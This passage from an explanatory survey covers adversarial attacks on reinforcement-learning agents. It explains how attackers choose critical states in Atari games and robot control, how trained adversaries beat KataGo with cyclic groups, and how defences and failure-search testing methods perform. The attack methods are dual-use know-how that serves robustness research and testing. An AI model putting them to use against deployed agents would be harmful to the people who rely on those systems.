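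The attack needed one altered step to succeed against the racing car and two in Pong and Breakout. These figures aren't directly comparable with Lin and colleagues' 25%. Two altered frames can't make a strong Pong player lose an entire game, so success here probably means causing a much smaller loss. The method needs much more computation as N grows, since six actions give 36 sequences of length two but 7,776 of length five. An alternative in the same study trains a second agent to decide when to attack and which action to force. It needs no hand-written danger score, and it needed fewer than five steps on four simulated robots.

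### Finding critical states from videos

An adversary can also learn to recognise critical states from recordings of whole games. EDGE, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, predicts the final result from a recording and finds the steps on which the prediction depends, in order to explain why an agent won or lost. StateMask, which *RICE* (2024) uses, instead learns at which steps it can replace an agent's action with a random one without affecting the final reward, and treats the remaining steps as important.

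In *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) identified critical states using only video frames and final results, without the agent's actions or parameters. They trained two networks together. One predicts the result from a sequence of frames, and the other, a detector, gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1. The detector learns to give high weights to only a few frames, which should be enough to predict the result, while the remaining frames should be useless for predicting it.

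They tested the detector on Pong recordings of 200 frames by disturbing the victim's action in the 30 states with the highest weights. When the detector had learned from recordings of the same victim, the victim's win rate fell by 78 percentage points, compared with 65 for EDGE, the previous best method. Disturbing actions shows where mistakes lead to losses, but not whether a small change to the observation could cause those mistakes.

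Liu and colleagues then attacked victims whose recordings they had not used to train the detector. The table shows the drop in win rate in percentage points. "Several policies" means that the training set consisted of recordings from a variety of agents.

| Victim | 30 random states | Detector trained on one policy | Detector trained on several policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included in the training data | 55 | 78 | 86 |
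| New random seed | 63 | 31 | 85 |
| Different amount of training | 50 | 31 | 84 |
| Different network architecture | 50 | 40 | 77 |

On unfamiliar victims, the detector trained on one policy was worse than choosing 30 states at random, apparently because the frames that mattered in one agent's games weren't the ones that mattered in another's. Training on more varied recordings solved the problem. Both training sets contained 21,500 recordings, so the improvement didn't come from having more data. However, 61% of the games in the narrow set were wins, compared with 81% in the varied one, and this could have contributed.

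For a different architecture, varied data raised the detector's score to 76.50 points, from 39.55 when it was trained on one policy. The paper understates this improvement because it starts from 49.85, the result for random states. Liu and colleagues also conclude that a detector will work on any unseen policy if its data covers the states of the environment. The results on the three kinds of new victim support this for Pong, where most skilled agents play in a similar way, but a test on one game can't establish it in general.

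The random baseline casts some doubt on the comparison with older methods. Choosing 30 states at random lowered the familiar victim's win rate by 55 points (the paper prints this figure without a minus sign, probably by mistake), whereas four of the five older methods lowered it by only 20 to 30. The older methods' results come from an earlier paper, so the victims may have differed.

In these experiments, the problem of coverage also arises in choosing when to attack. An adversary with access to the victim can learn when to attack from recordings of that victim alone, but one preparing for an unknown victim should collect recordings from several agents.

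### STAR and the claim that spreading visits helps

The robot study by Zhang and colleagues from 2025, which showed the benefit of aiming a perturbation at a robot's front sensors, also introduced an attack called STAR. Its state mask chooses which parts of each observation to disturb most. The perturbation is

b × M_soft(s) × sign(gradient), where M_soft(s) = βM(s) + (1 − β)(1 − M(s)).

The mask M(s) is a list of ones and zeros that marks the important sensor readings. With β = 0.75, for example, a marked reading changes by 75% of the budget and an unmarked one by 25%. The adversary trains a neural network to produce the mask, using reinforcement learning on attacked rollouts. The gradient sets the direction of the changes, so the adversary only has to learn which readings to change more.

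STAR attacks at every step, so its state mask doesn't choose among states, despite the name. It also perturbs every reading at least slightly. In tests on walking robots, however, the perturbations followed a regular rhythm, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that STAR finds important moments in each stride as well as important readings.

They base STAR on two conditions for a successful attack, one necessary and one sufficient. The sufficient condition, for environments with negative rewards, is

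δ ≥ κ × p_max × D.

Here p_max is the highest probability of any state under attack, D is the distance between the victim's action probabilities with and without the attack, and κ is a positive constant that depends on γ and the rewards. The term δ is supposed to measure the total change in behaviour:

δ = Σ_s d_π′(s) Σ_a [π′(a | s) − π(a | s)].

Zhang and colleagues argue that a smaller p_max makes the condition easier to meet, so an attack gets stronger if it spreads the victim's visits over more states.

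The condition doesn't support this conclusion. In every state, the probabilities add up to 1 both with and without the attack, so δ is always zero and the condition can hold only if the attack changes nothing. The problem arises in the proof, which replaces the separate rewards for each action with one constant. The increases and decreases in probability then cancel.

Correcting δ would not by itself make the argument valid. The term with p_max bounds the error in an estimate of the loss, so reducing that term can raise the loss that the theorem guarantees without necessarily raising the actual loss.

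According to the performance difference lemma, the actual loss depends on which states the victim visits under attack and how much it loses in each. Suppose an attack reduces the victim's reward by 1 point per step in one state and by 0.1 in each of nine others. If the victim spends all its time in the first state, it loses 1 point per step. If it divides its time evenly among all ten, it loses an average of 0.19. Spreading the visits this way increases the loss only if the victim would otherwise stay in one of the nine states where it loses 0.1. In the three-state environment from the earlier sections, the most damaging attack kept the victim in a single state forever.

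The argument for training on common states is therefore compatible with driving the victim into new ones. The adversary should aim for states where it can do a lot of damage, and these then become common under attack. A walking robot that stumbles will pass through more varied positions than one with a steady gait, but the damage may cause the variety instead of resulting from it.

STAR's training objective doesn't directly promote variety in the states the victim visits either. Apart from the victim's reward, it contains two terms that make the perturbations and the victim's actions more predictable. Neither term measures which states the victim visits, and more predictable actions could just as easily concentrate the visits on a few states as spread them out.

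STAR outperformed the attacks that Zhang and colleagues compared it with. They tested it on two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo at b = 0.025 and ANYmal at b = 0.1, with 20 runs per attack. The table shows how far each attack lowered the average reward per step. DI²-FGSM was the strongest of the other attacks on both robots. It is a variant of the fast gradient sign method that randomly transforms the input before computing each gradient.

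| Attack | Aliengo | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 13.0% | 20.6% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 25.5% | 35.8% |
| DI²-FGSM, 20 steps | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| STAR | 33.9% | 45.4% |

STAR's lead over DI²-FGSM is about two standard errors on Aliengo and four on ANYmal, so the ANYmal result is more secure. STAR also slowed both robots the most and made them fall most often. But it was the only attack compared that learned from the victim's reward. A test against SA-RL or PA-AD, which also learn from that reward, would show whether the mask adds anything. The ablation varied only the perturbation budget, so it can't separate the effects of the mask, the reward and the two extra terms. No experiment tested whether spreading the victim's visits makes an attack stronger.

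### Frequency times cost

A state deserves attention in proportion to how often the victim visits it, multiplied by what a wrong action there costs. This product follows directly from the performance difference lemma. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, use it to find critical states for an adversary that is an opponent in the same game, such as sumo wrestling, and can't alter observations. Their method learns in which states to replace the victim's action with a random one, with a limit on the number of replacements. It estimates the resulting return as

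(return under the previous choice of states) + Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_a π(a | s) A(s, a),

where ρ(s) is how often the victim visits state s, with later visits discounted, and A is the advantage. Both come from the previous round, so the estimate is reliable only for small changes. Jiang and colleagues therefore penalise large changes. The opponent then earns extra reward during training for disrupting the victim in the selected states.

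A made-up Pong rollout of 1,000 steps shows how the two factors combine. For simplicity, the losses in this example add up, and the attack does not change how often the agent visits each state.

| Position of the ball | Visits | Loss per wrong action | Visits × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far away | 900 | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| Approaching | 90 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| About to pass the paddle | 10 | 1 | 10 |

An adversary computing a universal perturbation should weight these three groups by their shares of the possible damage, which are 6%, 29% and 65%. Weighting by visits alone would put 90% of the weight on the first group, and weighting by loss alone would put less than 5% on the middle group.

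When the adversary chooses moments during a rollout, it no longer matters how rare a state is once the victim is in it. The adversary compares the loss it can cause now with the loss it could cause by saving the alteration for later. The frequency of each kind of state still determines how large a loss justifies an attack. With 20 alterations, the adversary in this example should attack all 10 times that the ball is about to pass the paddle and 10 of the 90 times that it is approaching. The victim then loses 10.5 points, which is 68% of the possible damage, from 2% of the alterations needed to attack at every moment. It would lose about 0.3 points if the 20 moments were chosen at random.

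Existing methods, including Tekgul and colleagues' filter and RAT's learned weights, often estimate only part of the product. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* estimates how much a perturbation in a state will affect later reward, but uses the estimate to choose the perturbation rather than when to attack.

In practice, several wrong actions together can lose less or more than the sum of their separate losses. Two wrong actions in the same rally can lose only one point, so the second may be wasted. Several mistakes in a row can also do far more harm than the same number spread out. For one of Grushin and colleagues' Beamrider agents, a single random action had little effect in most states, but 16 in a row usually did noticeable damage. An adversary with 16 alterations might therefore do better with one burst than with the 16 highest-scoring single moments. To find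 out, it has to measure the loss from whole bursts, because scores for individual steps don't show how the effects of mistakes combine.

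## When rarely visited states are the right ones to attack

A state that almost never occurs in ordinary play can still matter a great deal if someone can cause it. An opponent can make moves that no sensible player would make, and a user can put a household robot in a room unlike any it has encountered. The environment can also change by itself, as when a road freezes. Clean rollouts leave out these cases, so an adversary who relies on them could miss the victim's worst weaknesses.

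This objection is compatible with the argument that only visited states contribute to the damage. It concerns whether to count the visits the victim makes in its usual surroundings or those it makes when facing this particular adversary.

### Four kinds of reachability

To choose a sample, the adversary has to know which states it can make the victim reach. Four sets of states are easy to confuse:

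- Visited states come up in clean rollouts, with the usual opponent and the usual environment.
- States reachable under an observation attack come up when the adversary alters what the victim observes, within the perturbation budget, and everything else behaves as usual.
- States reachable by an opponent's moves come up when the victim observes everything correctly but the opponent may do anything the rules allow.
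- Merely legal states obey the rules, but getting to them may require the victim to make moves that it would never make.

An imaginary board game shows how much depends on what the adversary controls. Each side makes five moves, each chosen from ten options. The victim always plays its top-ranked move, and its usual opponent always gives the same reply to a given position. An observation attack can at most make the victim play its second-ranked move.

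| What the adversary controls | Different games that can occur |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| The victim's observations | 32 |
| The opponent's moves | 100,000 |
| Observations and the opponent's moves | 3.2 million |
| Every move on both sides | 10 billion |

The adversary should sample from the games in its own row. If it plays the opponent, it learns almost nothing from the single clean game. Random legal games are no better, because the victim follows its own policy throughout in only one of every 100,000. Similarly, in Pong, an adversary that controls the other paddle should include steep shots that the built-in opponent never plays. For an adversary that can alter only the victim's observations, positions where the victim's paddle is in the wrong place matter more.

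The performance difference lemma also covers a hostile opponent, but only when applied to the opponent's policy. The lemma assumes a fixed environment, and a new opponent changes the victim's environment, whereas the opponent's environment stays fixed because the victim does not change. The hostile opponent's gain over the usual one is therefore an average over the states in the hostile opponent's games.

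### Pointless stones in recorded Go games

Go is the best-studied case. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of about 10¹⁷² possible states, so any set of recorded games contains only a tiny fraction of them.

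The usual victim is KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits (or simulations) per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human when it uses at least about 128 visits per move.

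Go networks can be badly wrong about patterns that rarely occur in their training games. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem in which Black can save a group by first letting White capture several stones. Partway through, the network rated White's position at 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers suggest that such patterns may be too rare in the training data.

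Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, searched for mistakes near ordinary positions by adding one or two pointless stones to positions from recorded games. A stone counted as pointless if it changed the chance of winning by no more than passing would, within a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They used KataGo itself, with 800 simulations per move, to check this. They also gave it the best move in the original position as a hint, so that the added stones would be less likely to distort its evaluation.

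They tested two attacks. The value attack succeeds if the victim's estimate of its chance of winning is off by at least 50 percentage points. The policy attack succeeds if the victim chooses a move that reduces that chance by at least 50 points. The table shows the share of 19 recorded games in which each attack on KataGo succeeded.

| Attack | Stones added | No search | 50 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
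| Value | One | 100% | 53% |
| Value | Up to two | 100% | 58% |
| Policy | One | 84% | 21% |
| Policy | Up to two | 100% | 68% |

These figures show that serious mistakes exist close to ordinary play. They do not give the probability that KataGo makes a mistake, because an attack counts as successful if it finds one bad position anywhere in the game, and each game offered about 600,000 altered positions to choose from. Amateur players quickly confirmed that the added stones were pointless in 90% of a sample of 100 cases. They could also identify all the mistakes KataGo made without search, and 70% of those it made with search.

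The attack found fewer mistakes in recorded games where one player was far stronger than the other. In 20 games where the weaker side had only five simulations per move, the one-stone policy attack never succeeded, even against KataGo without search. Lan and colleagues suggest that a bad move seldom changes the winner when one side is so far ahead. A tester who used only lopsided games would therefore have overestimated the network's robustness.

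An opponent may be unable to create these positions. Each alteration adds one turn for each side, and the victim has to waste its turn by passing or placing a pointless stone. KataGo's network also receives the most recent moves, so the altered input implies that KataGo has just played a poor one. Wang and colleagues criticise the attack for this reason, and add that an adversary who could force the victim's moves could win by making it resign.

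Lan and colleagues' results partly support the criticism. They averaged the network's advice over two orderings of the recent moves, which makes it depend less on the last move. This reduced the success rate of the policy attack without search from 84% to 58% with one stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two. The implausible history therefore explains some of the mistakes, but not most. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not systematically guide the victim into the positions they found.

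### An opponent that leads KataGo into unusual positions

Wang and colleagues solved that problem by training an adversary that plays as the opponent and makes only legal moves. The adversary learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies during search. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the full program, so training began against an early, weaker version and moved on to stronger versions with more search.

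Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by luring it into passing too early. Lan and colleagues objected that these wins depended on an unusual way of scoring the final board. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo to pass only when passing could not affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

They repeated the training against the patched program and obtained the cyclic adversary, which doesn't rely on passing. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary first builds a group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo keeps rating the ring as safe and misses many chances to save it before the adversary captures it.

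The cyclic adversary won all 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo when KataGo played without search, 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 72% when it used 10 million. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs, but human experts have learned its method and used it to beat superhuman programs.

Clean games would have been a bad place to look for this weakness. In self-play, both sides have the same strengths and blind spots, so neither has learned to build such rings or to punish them. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) suggests that playing only against an equal discourages exploration and leaves the program with a way of judging groups that fails on rings. As the adversary improves, its own games contain more of these positions, so its training sample changes with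 the attack, as in the attacked rollouts described earlier.

### Defences trained on the adversary's positions

If rare positions cause the problem, adding them to the training data is an obvious remedy. KataGo's developer began doing this in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent.

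Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. In one, they trained a victim and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, and the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. This tested whether local processing caused the weakness.

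The table shows how often the adversary won. Where a win rate is for a particular amount of search, the victim's visits per move are in brackets. The 27% comes from the *Adversarial policies in Go* website.

| Victim | Adversaries from before the defence | Adversary retrained against this victim |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo without a defence | 97% (4,096) | – |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
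| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Each defence stopped almost all of the old attacks but failed against a new one. KataGo's developer then added positions from two of the new adversaries to the training data. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. Most of the successful attacks still used rings, but the rings differed in size, location or the stones inside them. A human treats these as minor variations, but the networks did not generalise from one to the next.

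Not every new attack used a ring. One adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits by inducing it to give away two stones, after which a rule against repeating positions prevented it from recapturing. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more. Training an agent on one family of rare states can therefore leave it vulnerable in another.

The defences did make attacks harder. An adversary, trained against the nine-round victim with under 5% of that victim's computation, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The final adversary from the nine rounds did much better at high visit counts, but used 26% of the victim's computation.

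Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more encouraging result by mixing convolutional and transformer layers. They started games from 24 recorded positions that already contained a ring, and played each position 30 times against the cyclic adversary. They compared two networks that had learned from human games. The small convolutional network lost 70% of these games, and the mixed network lost 24%.

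This test measures how well a network plays once a ring exists, but not whether the adversary can create one. Ju and colleagues also did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. Every defence in the table looked good until someone trained a new adversary against it, so the 24% could be much too favourable.

A search found no published test of a retrained cyclic adversary against KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks, so it is unclear how vulnerable they are to one. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that the top-ranked professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. That result doesn't settle the question, because Shin had a two-stone head start and won the deciding game through ordinary strong play, by concentrating on territory.

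### Can the agent carry out the failing run?

Testers face the same question of reachability when they search for failures. The probability that a run fails is a sum over dangerous states:

risk = Σ_s (probability that s is the first dangerous state in a run) × (probability of failure from s).

A state that no run reaches adds nothing to the sum, even if the agent always fails there. Any driver will crash a simulated car that starts one metre from a wall at motorway speed, so we can't judge the driver's skill from the crash.

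Such a failure can still be a useful lead. A tester can look for a similar state that the agent does reach, or train an opponent to cause the failure, as Lan and colleagues propose. Testers should do the same after faster searches that don't train an opponent, such as MADRID, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes as a way to find adversarial settings for teams of agents.

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a check for reachability into their method, STARLA. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most promising candidates. Here the candidates are whole runs, and the method works as follows:

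1. The tester records runs of the agent from random starting conditions.
2. The algorithm favours runs with a low reward, runs in which the agent is unsure of its actions, and runs that a classifier rates as likely to fail.
3. It joins the beginning of one run to the end of another at states where the agent's action values are nearly the same. It also changes some states slightly and lets the agent continue from there.
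4. At the end, the tester replays the candidates from their starting states and discards those that the agent will not carry out.

The last step is necessary because a spliced run may never have happened. Two different states can have similar action values, so the second half of the run may not follow from the first.

However, the check is lenient. If the agent chooses a different action from the one in the candidate run, the tester shows it the state from that run instead of the current one, and discards the run only if the agent still chooses a different action. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify this on the grounds that real sensors are noisy and the two states were usually similar. The cosine distance was below 0.25 for 94% of such pairs in one of their tasks and 99% in the other. But a cosine distance of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees, and the measure ignores differences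 in the lengths of the state vectors. The agent can therefore produce the surviving runs under an observation attack of some size, but it might never produce them without one.

STARLA found more failures than random testing with the same number of runs. In CartPole, where the cart failed by leaving its track, STARLA found 2,367 failures on average, compared with 1,789 for random testing. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley without crossing the left edge, it found 466, compared with 390. But these agents failed often even under random testing, in about 33% of CartPole runs and 13% of Mountain Car runs, so the experiment doesn't show how well STARLA finds rare failures.

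### Failures too rare for ordinary testing

Some failures are so rare that a tester will probably miss them, even though they happen without an adversary. Suppose an agent fails catastrophically once in 100,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the probability of finding no failure in N of them is

(1 − 0.00001)ᴺ ≈ e^(−N/100,000).

| Test runs | Expected failures | Probability of finding none |
|---|---|---|
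| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% |

If an agent fails once in 100,000 runs on average, a tester needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At one minute per run, that takes 208 days. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value requires about 100 failures, or 10 million runs. The average return barely reflects these failures. If each one reduces a run's return by 1,000 points, the average falls by only 0.01 points.

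Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After about 300,000 training runs, the agent fell only about once in 110,000 runs. Learning directly from these falls which starting positions are dangerous would have required many more than 300,000 runs.

Uesato and colleagues therefore used data from earlier versions of the humanoid, which had fallen much more often during training, partly because they still took random actions to explore. The researchers trained a network on those runs to predict the probability of failure from the starting position, the stage of training and the amount of randomness in the agent's actions. They then drew many starting positions from the environment, ran the final agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell.

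On the humanoid, the search took a median of 33 runs to find a failure, while random testing took about 110,000. The median reduction was a factor of 3,100. The search took 6 minutes and training the predictor took 70, compared with 77 hours of random testing. For a simulated racing car, where any collision with a wall counted as a failure, the search took a median of 5 runs and random testing took 1,000, with a median reduction of a factor of 198.

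The predictor only has to rank the starting positions by difficulty, not estimate the final agent's failure rate accurately, so it works if positions that were difficult for the weaker agents are still relatively difficult for the final one. If the final agent fails in a new way, the weaker agents' runs contain no sign of it. A simpler method, which reran the starts that had led to failures during training, had a related problem. It found no failures for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle those starts but could still fall from others.

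Every starting position here comes from the environment itself, unlike Lan and colleagues' altered boards, so each failure the search finds could also happen in normal use. The method leaves out failures that only an opponent or an observation attack could cause.

Runs from deliberately difficult starts exaggerate the failure rate, but a tester can correct for this by weighting each failure:

estimated rate = average of (1 if the run fails, otherwise 0) × p(x)/q(x),

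where p(x) is how often start x occurs naturally and q(x) is how often the tester chose it. Suppose that one start in 1,000 is awkward, and that the agent fails from 1% of the awkward starts and never from the others. The true rate is then one in 100,000. A tester who takes half of 20,000 runs from awkward starts can expect 100 failures. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/20,000, which is again one in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10 million runs to produce as many failures.

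The tester still has to include the starts that seem safe. In this example, one unexpected failure from an ordinary start would have a weight of almost 2 and make the estimate eleven times higher. A tester who left out the ordinary starts would miss that failure.

Uesato and colleagues show that it is most efficient to sample starting states in proportion to their natural frequency times the square root of their true failure probability. In practice, they use the predicted probability. For the humanoid, 15,000 runs were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

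### Why clean tests flatter the defender

A defender who measures robustness only on clean on-policy states makes the same mistake as an adversary who trains only on them. Suppose a Go program misplays 90% of the positions of a certain kind, and such a position comes up in one in 100,000 games of self-play. In a clean test, these positions cause a serious mistake in only 0.0009% of games. If an opponent can lead the program into such a position in half of all games, the program makes a serious mistake in at least 45% of them. The concentrability coefficient from the discussion of coverage expresses this gap. Here a game is 50,000 times as likely to include such a position under attack as in the clean test, so the clean result gives almost no guarantee about play under attack.

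Clean tests can also fail to distinguish good agents from bad ones. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their humanoid from different stages of training. Random testing never found a failure in 36 of them, even after 500,000 runs, so it could not rank those 36. The guided search led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected on average.

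Adding known attacks to the test is only a partial solution. The December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to the original cyclic adversary, but at 4,096 visits it lost 65% of games to a retrained one. The defender should therefore train a new adversary against the finished agent and give it the same access that a real attacker would have.

Even then, a failed attack may only mean that the adversary had too little training. In the nine-round experiment, three of the intermediate victims seemed unusually robust, but the final adversary beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries' training had stalled. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much computation it takes to train an adversary that wins and whether the agent can overcome the attack with more search. They propose to include both in measures of robustness.
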